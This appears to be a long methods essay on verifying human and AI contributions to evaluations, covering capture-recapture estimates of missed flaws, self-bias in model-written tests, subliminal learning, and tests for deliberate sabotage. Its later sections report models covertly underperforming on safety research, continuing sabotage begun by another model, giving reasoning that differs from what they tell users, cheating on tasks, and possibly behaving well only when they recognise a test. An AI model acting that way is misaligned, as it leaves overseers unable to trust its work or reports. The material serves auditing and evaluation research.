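Reviewers can't discover a flaw that a tester left out of a report by rerunning the attacks the report describes. If the developer has a complete log of the test, reviewers can search it for harmful replies that the tester received and didn't report. This catches a tester who found the attack on the developer's own system, but not one who avoided testing the relevant area or worked out the attack on another copy of the model.

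A clean report from a capable tester may mean little even if the tester is honest. The Mythos scan covered 178,000 lines of curl's code and found one low-severity vulnerability. By the middle of the same release cycle, curl had 11 confirmed vulnerabilities. Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden* quotes Stenberg as saying that Mythos found none of the new ones. If a good tester can miss that much by accident, one missed flaw is not evidence of bad faith.

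The owner can measure how much a tester misses by seeding a separate copy of the system with, say, ten known flaws, such as old ones that the developer has since fixed. The testers know that seeded flaws may be present, but not what they are.

Suppose a team reports eight of the ten seeded flaws and 24 real ones. If the seeded flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, the team found about 80% of the real flaws. There are then about 24 / 0.8 = 30 real flaws, and the team missed about six. This estimate is rough because there are only ten seeds. The 95% interval for the team's success rate runs from 49% to 94%, so the total could be from about 25 to 49. If the seeded flaws are easier to find than the real ones, the estimate will be too low.

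Seeds can also reveal a tester who is protecting a model in one area. If an honest tester finds 80% of seeded flaws, the chance of missing all three placed among the biological questions is less than 1% (0.2³). As with gold questions for raters, the owner has to guess which area a dishonest tester would avoid and put seeds there. Seeds won't expose a tester who reports every seeded flaw but withholds a single real attack.

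A second team might find that attack. When two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings also gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it found half of all the flaws, its 10 are half the total, so there are about 20:

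N = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

Together, the teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four are still unfound. A common formula gives the estimated total a standard error of about three, so totals from 16 to about 25 are plausible.

The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and tested the same version with the same scope, that every flaw was equally easy to find, and that the reviewer correctly recognised which findings were the same. These assumptions rarely hold exactly, and unequal difficulty can make the estimate badly wrong. For example, suppose a system has 40 flaws, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the ten easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. Each team will find 12 on average, with about eight in common, so the formula will give an estimate of about 17 flaws instead of 40.

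Shared tools have the same effect, because teams that use the same AI model tend to find the same flaws. Stenberg's slides link curl's duplicates to people running the same tools, and maintainers have received reports of an identical flaw several days in a row. Two such teams would have nearly all their findings in common, which would make the owner's estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if the teams had divided the subjects between them, because few of their findings would overlap.

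False reports distort the estimate too, so the reviewer should verify the findings before counting them. If the second team adds five invented flaws to its list, the estimate rises from 20 to 30. If it instead hides two flaws that the first team didn't find, the estimate drops to 16.

The method is least useful when both teams have the same reason to withhold a finding. If both found the most dangerous of the six shared flaws and left it out, their lists would have 11 and 9 findings with 5 in common, and the estimate would be 19.8, almost the same as before. The owner should therefore choose teams that don't depend on the same client for their next contract.

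## Bias and hidden signals in data written by a model

Most of the checks an owner runs on people don't work on a model, which has no passport, degree or reputation and can't be deterred by the threat of losing pay. An owner who accepts questions, reference answers or grades from a model has to look instead at how the model was built and set up.

| What the owner wants to know | For a person | For a model |
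|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Identity document, account history | Exact version, with a hash of the weights if they are public |
| What shaped the work | Training, employers, personal ties | Who trained the model, on what data, and from which earlier model |
| What instructions applied | Project guidelines, and perhaps a secret sponsor's wishes | The full standing instructions and every prompt |
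| Who could profit | The contributor or a sponsor | The operator, meaning whoever ran the model |
| Whether the work can be repeated | Hardly ever | Thousands of times, while the version remains available |

The operator can have the same motives as a human contributor. An operator with a product to promote could choose a model whose questions favor it, write slanted instructions, or generate 1,000 questions and submit the ten that help the product most. The owner should ask the operator to declare any interests and count everything from one operator towards the same volume cap, however many models produced it. If a contributor passes off a chatbot's work as their own, the owner won't know to ask about any of this.

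It's safest for the owner to write the instructions and run the model. Otherwise, the operator should give the owner the model version, settings, instructions and all outputs, including rejected ones. The owner can then check these records by rerunning the model.

Suppose an operator submits ten questions and says they are the first ten that the model wrote. Model B alone answers seven of them correctly, and model A alone answers none. The owner sends the same instructions to the same version of the question-writing model and collects 1,000 new questions. B alone is right on 20% of these and A alone on 10%, so the model's questions do tend to favour B. But B would lead by seven or more in only about one in 1,700 batches of ten. The operator probably selected the questions or used different instructions.

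No human contributor could supply 1,000 fresh questions for comparison. With ten questions, the standard error of B's advantage is about 17 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is 1.7. But the owner needs reliable answers to the new questions, which may limit the number to a few hundred. Rerunning the model also measures only its habits under the conditions tried, so it can't rule out deliberate sabotage.

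### Why copies are not independent witnesses

An owner might have ten copies of a model grade the same reply and treat their agreement as confirmation. But the copies have identical weights and tend to make the same mistakes. If each of n raters has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between two raters' errors is r, the variance of their average rating is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

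The average of m independent raters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten copies of one model, with errors correlated at 0.8, count as 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2 independent raters. More copies barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Two different models whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as about 1.5, so adding a second model helps more than adding any number of copies.

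The same problem affects majority votes. If nine raters are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about one item in 1,100. If the raters all make the same mistakes, they are unanimously wrong on one item in ten.

The owner can estimate r from the trusted sample by correlating the raters' errors. Correlating their raw ratings would overestimate r, since two good raters agree mostly because both are right. The formula also leaves out any preference that all the copies share. If every copy rates its own developer's replies half a point too high, the average rating of those replies will be half a point too high no matter how many copies are used.

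### Models that ranked themselves first

Self-bias is the tendency of a test to favour the model that wrote or graded it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured it in three leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text graded the translations. The researchers converted the grades to ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks.

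| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Only one of them can be the best translator, so at least two of the tests gave the wrong winner. Claude came last on both of the other models' tests but won its own by the widest margin.

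The researchers measured self-bias by taking a model's rank on its own test and subtracting its average rank on the other two. For Claude, this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. A negative number means the model ranked better on its own test than it did on average on the others.

They also separated writing from grading. To isolate writing, they kept each model's texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a program built only to judge translations. To isolate grading, they had each model grade translations of texts written by people.

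| Self-bias | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grading only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writing and grading | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that bias from writing and bias from grading compound. Their significance tests show more bias from writing and grading together than from writing alone, but not more than from grading alone. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, the grading-only figure is larger than the combined one. The comparison with grading alone is rough because the grading-only texts came from a different source. Claude's results fit the claim best.

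Another weakness of the comparison with other models is that those models have their own biases. Most of the paper's authors also work for Google, which makes both Gemini and MetricX, although the paper reports unfavorable results for Gemini too.

The bias was much smaller when the source texts were in English. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model that is weak in a language tends to produce a few repetitive patterns, which it then handles better than other models do. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts degenerated into heavy repetition, and Gemini was usually better than the other models at cleaning up such text when translating it. But none of Claude's texts degenerated, and Claude had the largest combined bias, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

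They also tested open-ended chat and report that self-bias was close to zero in English and Korean. This holds for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.21 in both languages, nearly the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. An owner shouldn't assume that an English-language test is safe from self-bias.

### Where the advantage comes from

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures self-bias in models that write both the questions and the reference answers for a test. Self-bias is the model's relative score on its own test minus its relative score on a test written by people. The relative score is the model's accuracy divided by the average accuracy of a set of reference models. If a model gets 66% on the test written by people and 72% on its own, while the reference models average 60% on both, its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.20, and its self-bias is 0.10.

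Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Contamination apparently raised some models' scores on the human tests, making their self-bias look smaller than it was.

The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time.

| What came from the model | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
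| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Reference answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The parts add up to more than the overall bias, so they must overlap, but the reference answers clearly matter most. A model that writes a wrong reference answer often makes the same mistake when it takes the test, and is marked correct. To measure the effect of question choice, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer the questions, because using people would have cost too much, so the estimate of that effect depends on o3-mini's mistakes and tendencies.

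For an owner, this result is encouraging, because blind re-answering can catch many false reference answers, whoever or whatever wrote them.

### Crossing every writer, model and grader

The practical test for self-bias is to have every tested model answer every writer's questions and every grader mark all the answers. Suppose models A and B each write a set of questions and an independent expert writes a third set. Both models answer all three sets, and A, B and the expert each grade every answer. The table shows A's lead over B in percentage points.

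| Writer | A grades | B grades | Expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | +1 | +5 |
| B | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| Expert | +6 | −2 | +2 |

A leads by two points when the expert writes the questions and grades the answers. Reading across a row shows the effect of the grader, because the answers stay the same. Using A as the grader adds four points to A's lead, and using B subtracts four. Reading down a column shows the effect of the writer. Using A as the writer adds three points to A's lead, and using B subtracts three. If each model wrote and graded its own test, A would win by nine points on A's test and B would win by five on B's.

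In this example the two effects add together. If A's lead were 14 points when A both wrote and graded, the extra five points would be a sign that the effects compound. Real figures would also have sampling error, which the owner should estimate before relying on a difference of a few points.

The grid grows quickly, but most of the additional work is grading. With seven writers, seven models and seven graders, there are 343 combinations but only 49 sets of answers to collect. An owner who can't run the full grid can at least use a grader that isn't one of the models being tested. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) did this by using a Llama model to check replies from models in the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families.

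Outside graders seem to work well when the models they grade differ widely in quality. In Xu and colleagues' study, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba. Correlated preferences are still possible, for instance if a grader and a model it grades were trained on the same data.

The grid can show that one writer's questions favour B, but not why. The cause could be the writer model's ordinary habits or an operator's slanted instructions. To investigate, the owner can rerun the writer with plain instructions and check whether the advantage persists.

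### How far the remedies work

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce self-bias by making the texts more varied. For each model, they measured how much each text resembled the model's other texts, based on overlaps between short runs of characters. They then picked the 50 texts most like the others, the 50 least like them and a random 50, and measured the bias on each set in Bemba and Aymara.

| Self-bias | Least varied | Random | Most varied |
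|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only: Gemini | −0.240 | −0.207 | −0.170 |
| Writing only: GPT-4.1 | −0.296 | −0.240 | −0.195 |
| Writing only: Claude | −0.205 | −0.053 | 0.045 |
| Writing and grading: Gemini | −0.400 | −0.342 | −0.250 |
| Writing and grading: GPT-4.1 | −0.280 | −0.256 | −0.265 |
| Writing and grading: Claude | −0.685 | −0.616 | −0.600 |

The paper compares the most varied set with the least varied. For an owner, the random set is a better baseline, since it resembles what the model would supply without selection. Against that baseline, variety reduced the bias from writing the data but barely reduced the bias of GPT-4.1 and Claude when they also graded. Variety can't correct a grader that favours its own translations.

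Yuan and colleagues had more success using several models to write the tests. In their method, the models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and use one another's answers to correct the reference answers. The method then combines the resulting tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined results.

In mathematics, the first three steps only cut the average self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing the tests lowered it to 0.022, and weighting them lowered it to 0.014. Across all settings the researchers tried, the full method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens, the units of text developers usually charge for.

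Much of this improvement looks like dilution. If three writers each supply a third of the questions, and each writer's questions favour only that writer, a bias of 0.100 falls to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three writers and unweighted mixing, and 0.008 with seven writers.

Mixing questions from several writers works better against accidental bias than against planting. A dishonest operator who controls one of seven writers still supplies a seventh of the questions, far more than a sensible volume cap would allow. Weighting by agreement might reduce that share, but it would also penalise a writer whose unusual questions expose a weakness that the others miss.

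### Subliminal learning

Self-bias shows up in scores, so an owner can measure it. Data written by a model may also carry a trait that no reader can see. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through training data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described the effect, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026. The basic experiment has four steps:

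1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than before. The effect can also transmit misalignment, meaning broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour. Cloud and colleagues reported that it occurs only when teacher and student derive from the same base model. According to Nature Asia's summary of the published paper, the traits tested were simple, and more work is needed on how complex traits might pass between models.

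These experiments are about training, so they apply to evaluation only when someone trains a model on evaluation data or trains a grader on another model's ratings.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a model picked up a trait from data placed in its prompt, without any training. This would matter a great deal if it extended to test questions, since every test question enters a prompt. But a change in a model's stated preferences doesn't show that a test question could shift a benchmark score. Somebody would have to measure that directly.

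### The dispute over one training method

Most of the experiments on open models use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves each original table of weights, W₀, untouched and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + sBA,

where B and A are two narrow tables and s is a scaling factor. The width of those tables is the rank. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million entries, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 64,000.

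Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks and strongest in between. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The trait also depended heavily on the standing instructions. In one test, the researchers trained a Qwen student under instructions that called it ChatGPT. Its replies contained "wolf" 97.9% of the time under those same instructions, but only 0.9% of the time under instructions that called it Qwen. Anyone who tested the student only with the Qwen instructions would have missed the trait.

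Later results show that LoRA isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), full fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent, a basic way of updating weights, passed on a preference for dogs or lions to a small model, though more weakly than LoRA did. With AdamW, the more usual method, full fine-tuning had no effect at any of eight learning rates. The paper also cites work by Feng in which full fine-tuning had no effect with 10,000 examples but had one with far more data.

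Hu, Koyejo and Potts produced subliminal learning by training only the embedding matrix, the table that converts each token into numbers (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026). This worked even on Llama models that had shown almost no effect under the usual LoRA method. Nief and colleagues seem to be right that the effect is fragile and depends on the training method, but calling it an artefact of LoRA goes too far. They also point out that the original study got its most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't disclose its training method.

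Researchers also disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity towards a trait. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found this pattern when they created the teacher's trait with such a vector, but not when they used written instructions.

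Hadley and Gultepe think the trait passes from teacher to student through meaningless quirks in the weights that the two models share. To test this, they added the same random noise to both models. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the trait. The result supports their view but, as they acknowledge, doesn't prove that noise is the only carrier.

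Meaning does seem to affect which traits the student picks up. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different traits in each category, such as colours or cities. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A check for one suspected trait could therefore miss a real effect. These results don't necessarily contradict Hadley and Gultepe's, since the numbers could carry a meaningless signal that the student's own associations then spread to similar traits.

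### Effects that cross between models

Training a grader from a different model family may not stop it from picking up the teacher's traits. Hu and colleagues cite recent work in which traits passed between models without a shared base model when the teacher's data covered a broad range of subjects. They also studied a method that selects existing data instead of generating it. The method chose 25,000 of about 740,000 pairs of replies in a genuine preference dataset, picking those that agreed with a hidden instruction, such as one to flatter the user. Training on these pairs made all five student models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model used for the selection.

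Of these experiments, this one is the closest to planting by selection. Every chosen pair is genuine, so an owner who checked them one at a time would find no false labels. Only an owner with the full dataset could compare the selection against it, which might reveal a difference. The students were chat models, and the experiment doesn't show how strongly a grader trained on the pairs would favour flattery.

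### Tracing the effect to particular examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether it could find the examples responsible for subliminal learning. One common estimate is

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ q.

Here g is the example's gradient, which describes how training on the example would change the weights, and q is the gradient for the behaviour in question, such as answering "dog". H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the model's error is to each change. Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC. They also tried two simpler methods that compare only the directions of the gradients.

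The researchers tested three models with three animals each. For one Qwen model and dogs, training on the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest had as much effect as training on the whole dataset. For elephants in the same model, the ranking was much less informative. When the researchers ranked whole examples instead of tokens, EK-FAC had no statistically detectable success in three of the nine cases. The simpler methods did worse overall.

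A better signal came from "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Finding them requires several alternative teachers, which an owner who receives a finished dataset is unlikely to have. Attribution also requires something in advance, because the investigator must specify which behaviour to trace, so it is more useful for explaining a known fault than for screening data for unknown ones.

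Hadley and Gultepe report another possible signal. When they used a steering vector to create the teacher's trait, the average gradient of the data correlated with that vector. They haven't turned this into a working detector.

### Recovering the hidden instruction

Hu and colleagues' detector, SALVE, doesn't need a suspected trait. It looks for the standing instruction that would make the dataset most probable. If the teacher wrote its replies under instruction t, the model's average error on them under any other instruction s is

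L(s) = H + D(t, s),

where H is the unavoidable randomness in the replies and D measures how far the replies expected under s differ from those expected under t. D is zero when s and t are the same, so in theory the teacher's own instruction gives the lowest error.

SALVE cannot try every possible sentence, so it starts with a string of 128 numerical vectors in place of the instruction and adjusts them until they fit the data. It then has the model describe this "soft prompt" in words. These descriptions are often generic, so SALVE builds several versions one sentence at a time and keeps those that best predict the dataset.

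In 20 runs covering four animals, SALVE produced an instruction naming the right animal 18 times. An earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words did so seven times. The other methods never did, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed instructions. Asking a chatbot to look over a dataset is therefore a poor check for signals of this kind.

SALVE also named the trait in data that had no effect on the student. A positive result therefore shows that the data carries a signal, but not that a student trained on it will pick up the trait. When the researchers mixed biased number sequences with unrelated ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the point where the student's behaviour began to change.

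The search was much less reliable when a steering vector had created the teacher's trait. In about a third of those runs, it found an instruction that named the animal but chose another that fitted the data better. On the selected preference data, at least one of three runs usually gave a useful description of the trait, while runs on random preference data almost always gave generic instructions. Some descriptions contained invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one that correctly pointed to flattery.

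To use SALVE, an owner needs a model whose weights are available. In the experiments with number sequences, that model had also written the data. If a closed commercial model wrote the data, outsiders can't use that model with SALVE, and a substitute might give worse results.

### Training a grader on a model's ratings

An owner can look for a hidden preference by training two graders from the same base model, one on the suspect ratings and the other on trusted people's ratings of the same replies. If the suspect ratings carry a preference for B, the first grader should favour B more than the second does.

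*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the second grader is necessary. Even fine-tuning on data with no planted preference changed how often models expressed a trait. Trait expression also rose and fell during training, so a check at the end could miss a temporary peak. The most consistent remedy in the study was a penalty for moving too far from the original model, applied most strongly early in training. Paraphrasing the data and freezing some of the model's layers were less reliable.

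The owner should compare the two graders under both the standing instructions used in training and those planned for real use, and should include every company's models. Suppose each grader judges 1,000 pairs in which B's reply deserves to win half the time. The trusted grader picks B in 50% of them and the suspect grader picks B in 56%. If the two sets of judgments are treated as separate samples, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. This gives the owner good reason to reject the suspect grader, even without knowing whether the preference came from a hidden signal, ordinary self-bias or plainly false ratings.

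## Testing whether a model contributor sabotages on purpose

Self-bias and subliminal learning can distort a model's contributions without anyone intending it. A model could also do bad work on purpose, for example by writing false reference answers whenever they would help one company's products. Here "on purpose" means that the model's behaviour reliably serves some end across different situations, so an owner can test for it without settling whether a model has intentions in the human sense.

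A model that sabotages on purpose might get that goal from its training, an operator's instructions or someone who tampered with it. The false answers could look the same in each case, but the owner can quickly rewrite bad instructions and would have to replace a tampered model.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a February 2026 assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6, distinguishes two patterns of misalignment. A model with a coherent misaligned goal pursues it consistently and tries to hide it. A model with context-dependent misalignment pursues a harmful goal only in a narrow set of situations and makes no effort to protect it elsewhere. The second pattern is harder to rule out, because testers may never try the situation that triggers it. Anthropic expects narrow behaviours planted through poisoned training data to be especially difficult to catch.

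### Changing what is at stake

Asking a model about its motives is easy, but the answer is usually weak evidence. A confession is worth following up, and Anthropic found that models it had trained to lie about certain information readily admitted it when pressed. A denial is much less informative, since a model hiding something would also deny it. The model's written reasoning can help, but Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model fully explains how it reached its answer.

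A more informative test keeps the task the same and changes what depends on it. Suppose a model writes reference answers to chemistry questions. For a random half of the questions, it is told that the test will decide whether a newer model replaces it. For the other half, it is told about a decision that doesn't affect it. Experts then check the answers without knowing which instructions the model received. If 15% of the answers are false when the model's replacement is at stake and 5% are false otherwise, question difficulty can't explain the gap.

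The owner would need about 140 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would take about 1,050 answers per condition. The model can easily write that many, but somebody has to check them.

OpenAI researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. According to their account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capability work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

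Astra's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's automatic monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment. Most of the gap remained after the researchers excluded open refusals and cases where the reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when they removed every case where the reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt.

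Researchers disagree about the motive. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra found the tasks "sketchy" but didn't want to refuse openly. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help. Under either explanation, the main problem for the dataset's owner is that the model didn't disclose its underperformance, because the bad items look finished, while a refusal would have left a visible gap.

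### The UK tests of research assistants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most systematic public tests of whether models sabotage on purpose. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the assistant was studying itself, and whether a user was present. For example, they compared safety research, such as reducing a model's tendency to protect itself, with routine work, such as improving its mathematics.

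The tests covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automatic grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a subset and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused the safety work, generally because of the purpose of the research.

The test itself caused some refusals. A second model, told to look for misalignment, played the user and the computer system. It sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them troubling, for example by turning a mathematics task into doing pupils' homework for them. The researchers had to tone down its instructions for the routine tasks. An owner who has one model test another could likewise blame the tested model for behavior that the testing model caused.

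UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later round with 297 scenarios and four newer models. The models worked alone from start to finish, and people reviewed the automatic grades. None sabotaged the research unprompted, and the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, hardly ever refused. The paper of the same name, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, adds that all four sometimes completed only part of a task. Deliberate underperformance would look much the same, so it would help to know whether the models left tasks incomplete more often when the stakes were higher.

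In a separate test, each model took over a job partway through, after earlier steps written by another model had begun to sabotage the work. AISI recorded whether the model exposed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it.

| Model | Sabotaged unprompted | Continued sabotage already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Never | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Never | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | 3% |
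| Claude Opus 4.7 (early version) | Never | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued sabotage after earlier steps that contained open reasoning about it, in 65% of cases its own reasoning differed from what it told the user. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know the cause.

The continuation test provides less direct evidence than the unprompted one, because it puts the model in a situation it may never encounter. But one model often takes over another's work. An owner might have a second model finish a batch of test questions that the first one started, and the second could continue a slant it didn't introduce.

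### What a null result shows

All four models in the later round could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked to. This doesn't show that they recognised the test during the task, or that recognising it changed their behaviour. But a model that sabotaged only when it judged that it was unobserved would also have passed.

Suppose a model would sabotage a share *s* of real jobs, but recognises a test with probability *a* and then behaves well. Testers will see sabotage in a share

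s × (1 − a)

of their scenarios. If *s* is 10% and the model never recognises a test, 297 scenarios should produce about 30 cases, and the chance of seeing none is practically zero. If it recognises 95% of tests, the chance of seeing none is about 23%. At 99%, it is 74%. AISI's result is therefore strong evidence against indiscriminate sabotage in situations like those it tested, but weak evidence against a model that chooses its moment.

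The same doubt affects Opus 4.7's perfect result on the continuation test. Kirk and colleagues report that, notably more often than the other models, it suggested unprompted that it might be in a test, so it may have been more honest or just more alert to being tested. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card, its published document on the model's safety, that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

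More realistic simulation helps only up to a point. In the earlier round, models could barely distinguish AISI's version of ordinary coding work from real use, but the dramatic task in the sabotage scenarios still made them suspect a test. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real work.

An evaluation's owner can avoid much of the difficulty because they don't need to simulate a company. They can have the model write real items for the real benchmark and change only a sentence about how the items will be used between batches. The model might still notice that sentence, but the work itself would look the same as usual.

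### An audit of models trained to sabotage

Tests of ordinary models have found no clear sabotage, so they can't show how much sabotage the testers would catch. To measure that, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal work, and they didn't train the saboteurs to avoid detection. Two harmless models served as controls.

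An automated agent tested the five models using about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs without being told which model was which. He could use the agent's summaries, its scores for traits such as misaligned behaviour, and the transcripts, some of which included the models' private reasoning. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each control.

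Working alone, the agent exposed only the most blatant saboteur. It had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but those findings didn't appear in its overall summaries and barely changed the average scores. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 out of 10 and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

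He also missed some of it. In one case, a saboteur completed a sentence about its next deployment with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. The paper suggests this might be an effect of subliminal learning.

The controls behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the audit harder. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on the agent's scores alone. In other respects the audit was easy, because the saboteurs sometimes acted openly and their sabotage extended to coding work unrelated to Anthropic. The result is encouraging, but it gives no reliable detection rate because the test had only five models and one auditor, who was also an author of the paper.

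Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. No single transcript would prove sabotage, so auditors would have to compare average performance across tasks, which Anthropic's automated agents had not yet done effectively. An owner needs to read the most suspicious items to find rare, blatant sabotage, and to compare averages, as OpenAI did with Astra, to find frequent small failures.

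### Anthropic's risk report and METR's objections

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 concludes that the risk that the model's own actions will contribute to a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". It rates the evidence for several routes to harm, three of which concern sabotaged research or data.

| Route | What the model would have to do | Evidence that it has no such inclination | Monitoring |
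|---|---|---|---|
| Poor work throughout safety research | Simple acts, very often | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage of a few important experiments | Complex acts, rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning a later model's training data | Moderately complex acts, moderately often | Strong | Moderate |

Anthropic isn't confident that it would notice selective underperformance by comparing results across research areas. But it argues that because people still take part in every critical stage, such underperformance probably wouldn't make an experiment take more than four times as long. To catch poisoned data, it runs automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data, and staff regularly check samples by hand.

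The first and third routes therefore depend mainly on Anthropic's tests of how the model tends to behave. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disputes how sensitive those tests are. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in March 2026, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

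METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. For example, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not searched for cheating in the same way for both models. METR was left uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could hardly have hidden a misaligned goal from the tests, and only "mostly" agreed that the first and third routes carried little risk.

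One of METR's objections was to Anthropic's claim that very subtle data poisoning would struggle to compete with ordinary training on clean data. METR said that Anthropic hadn't given its reasoning and that the claim wasn't obviously true, but dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR says Anthropic's check led it to make one minor point less revealing but didn't affect its major conclusions.

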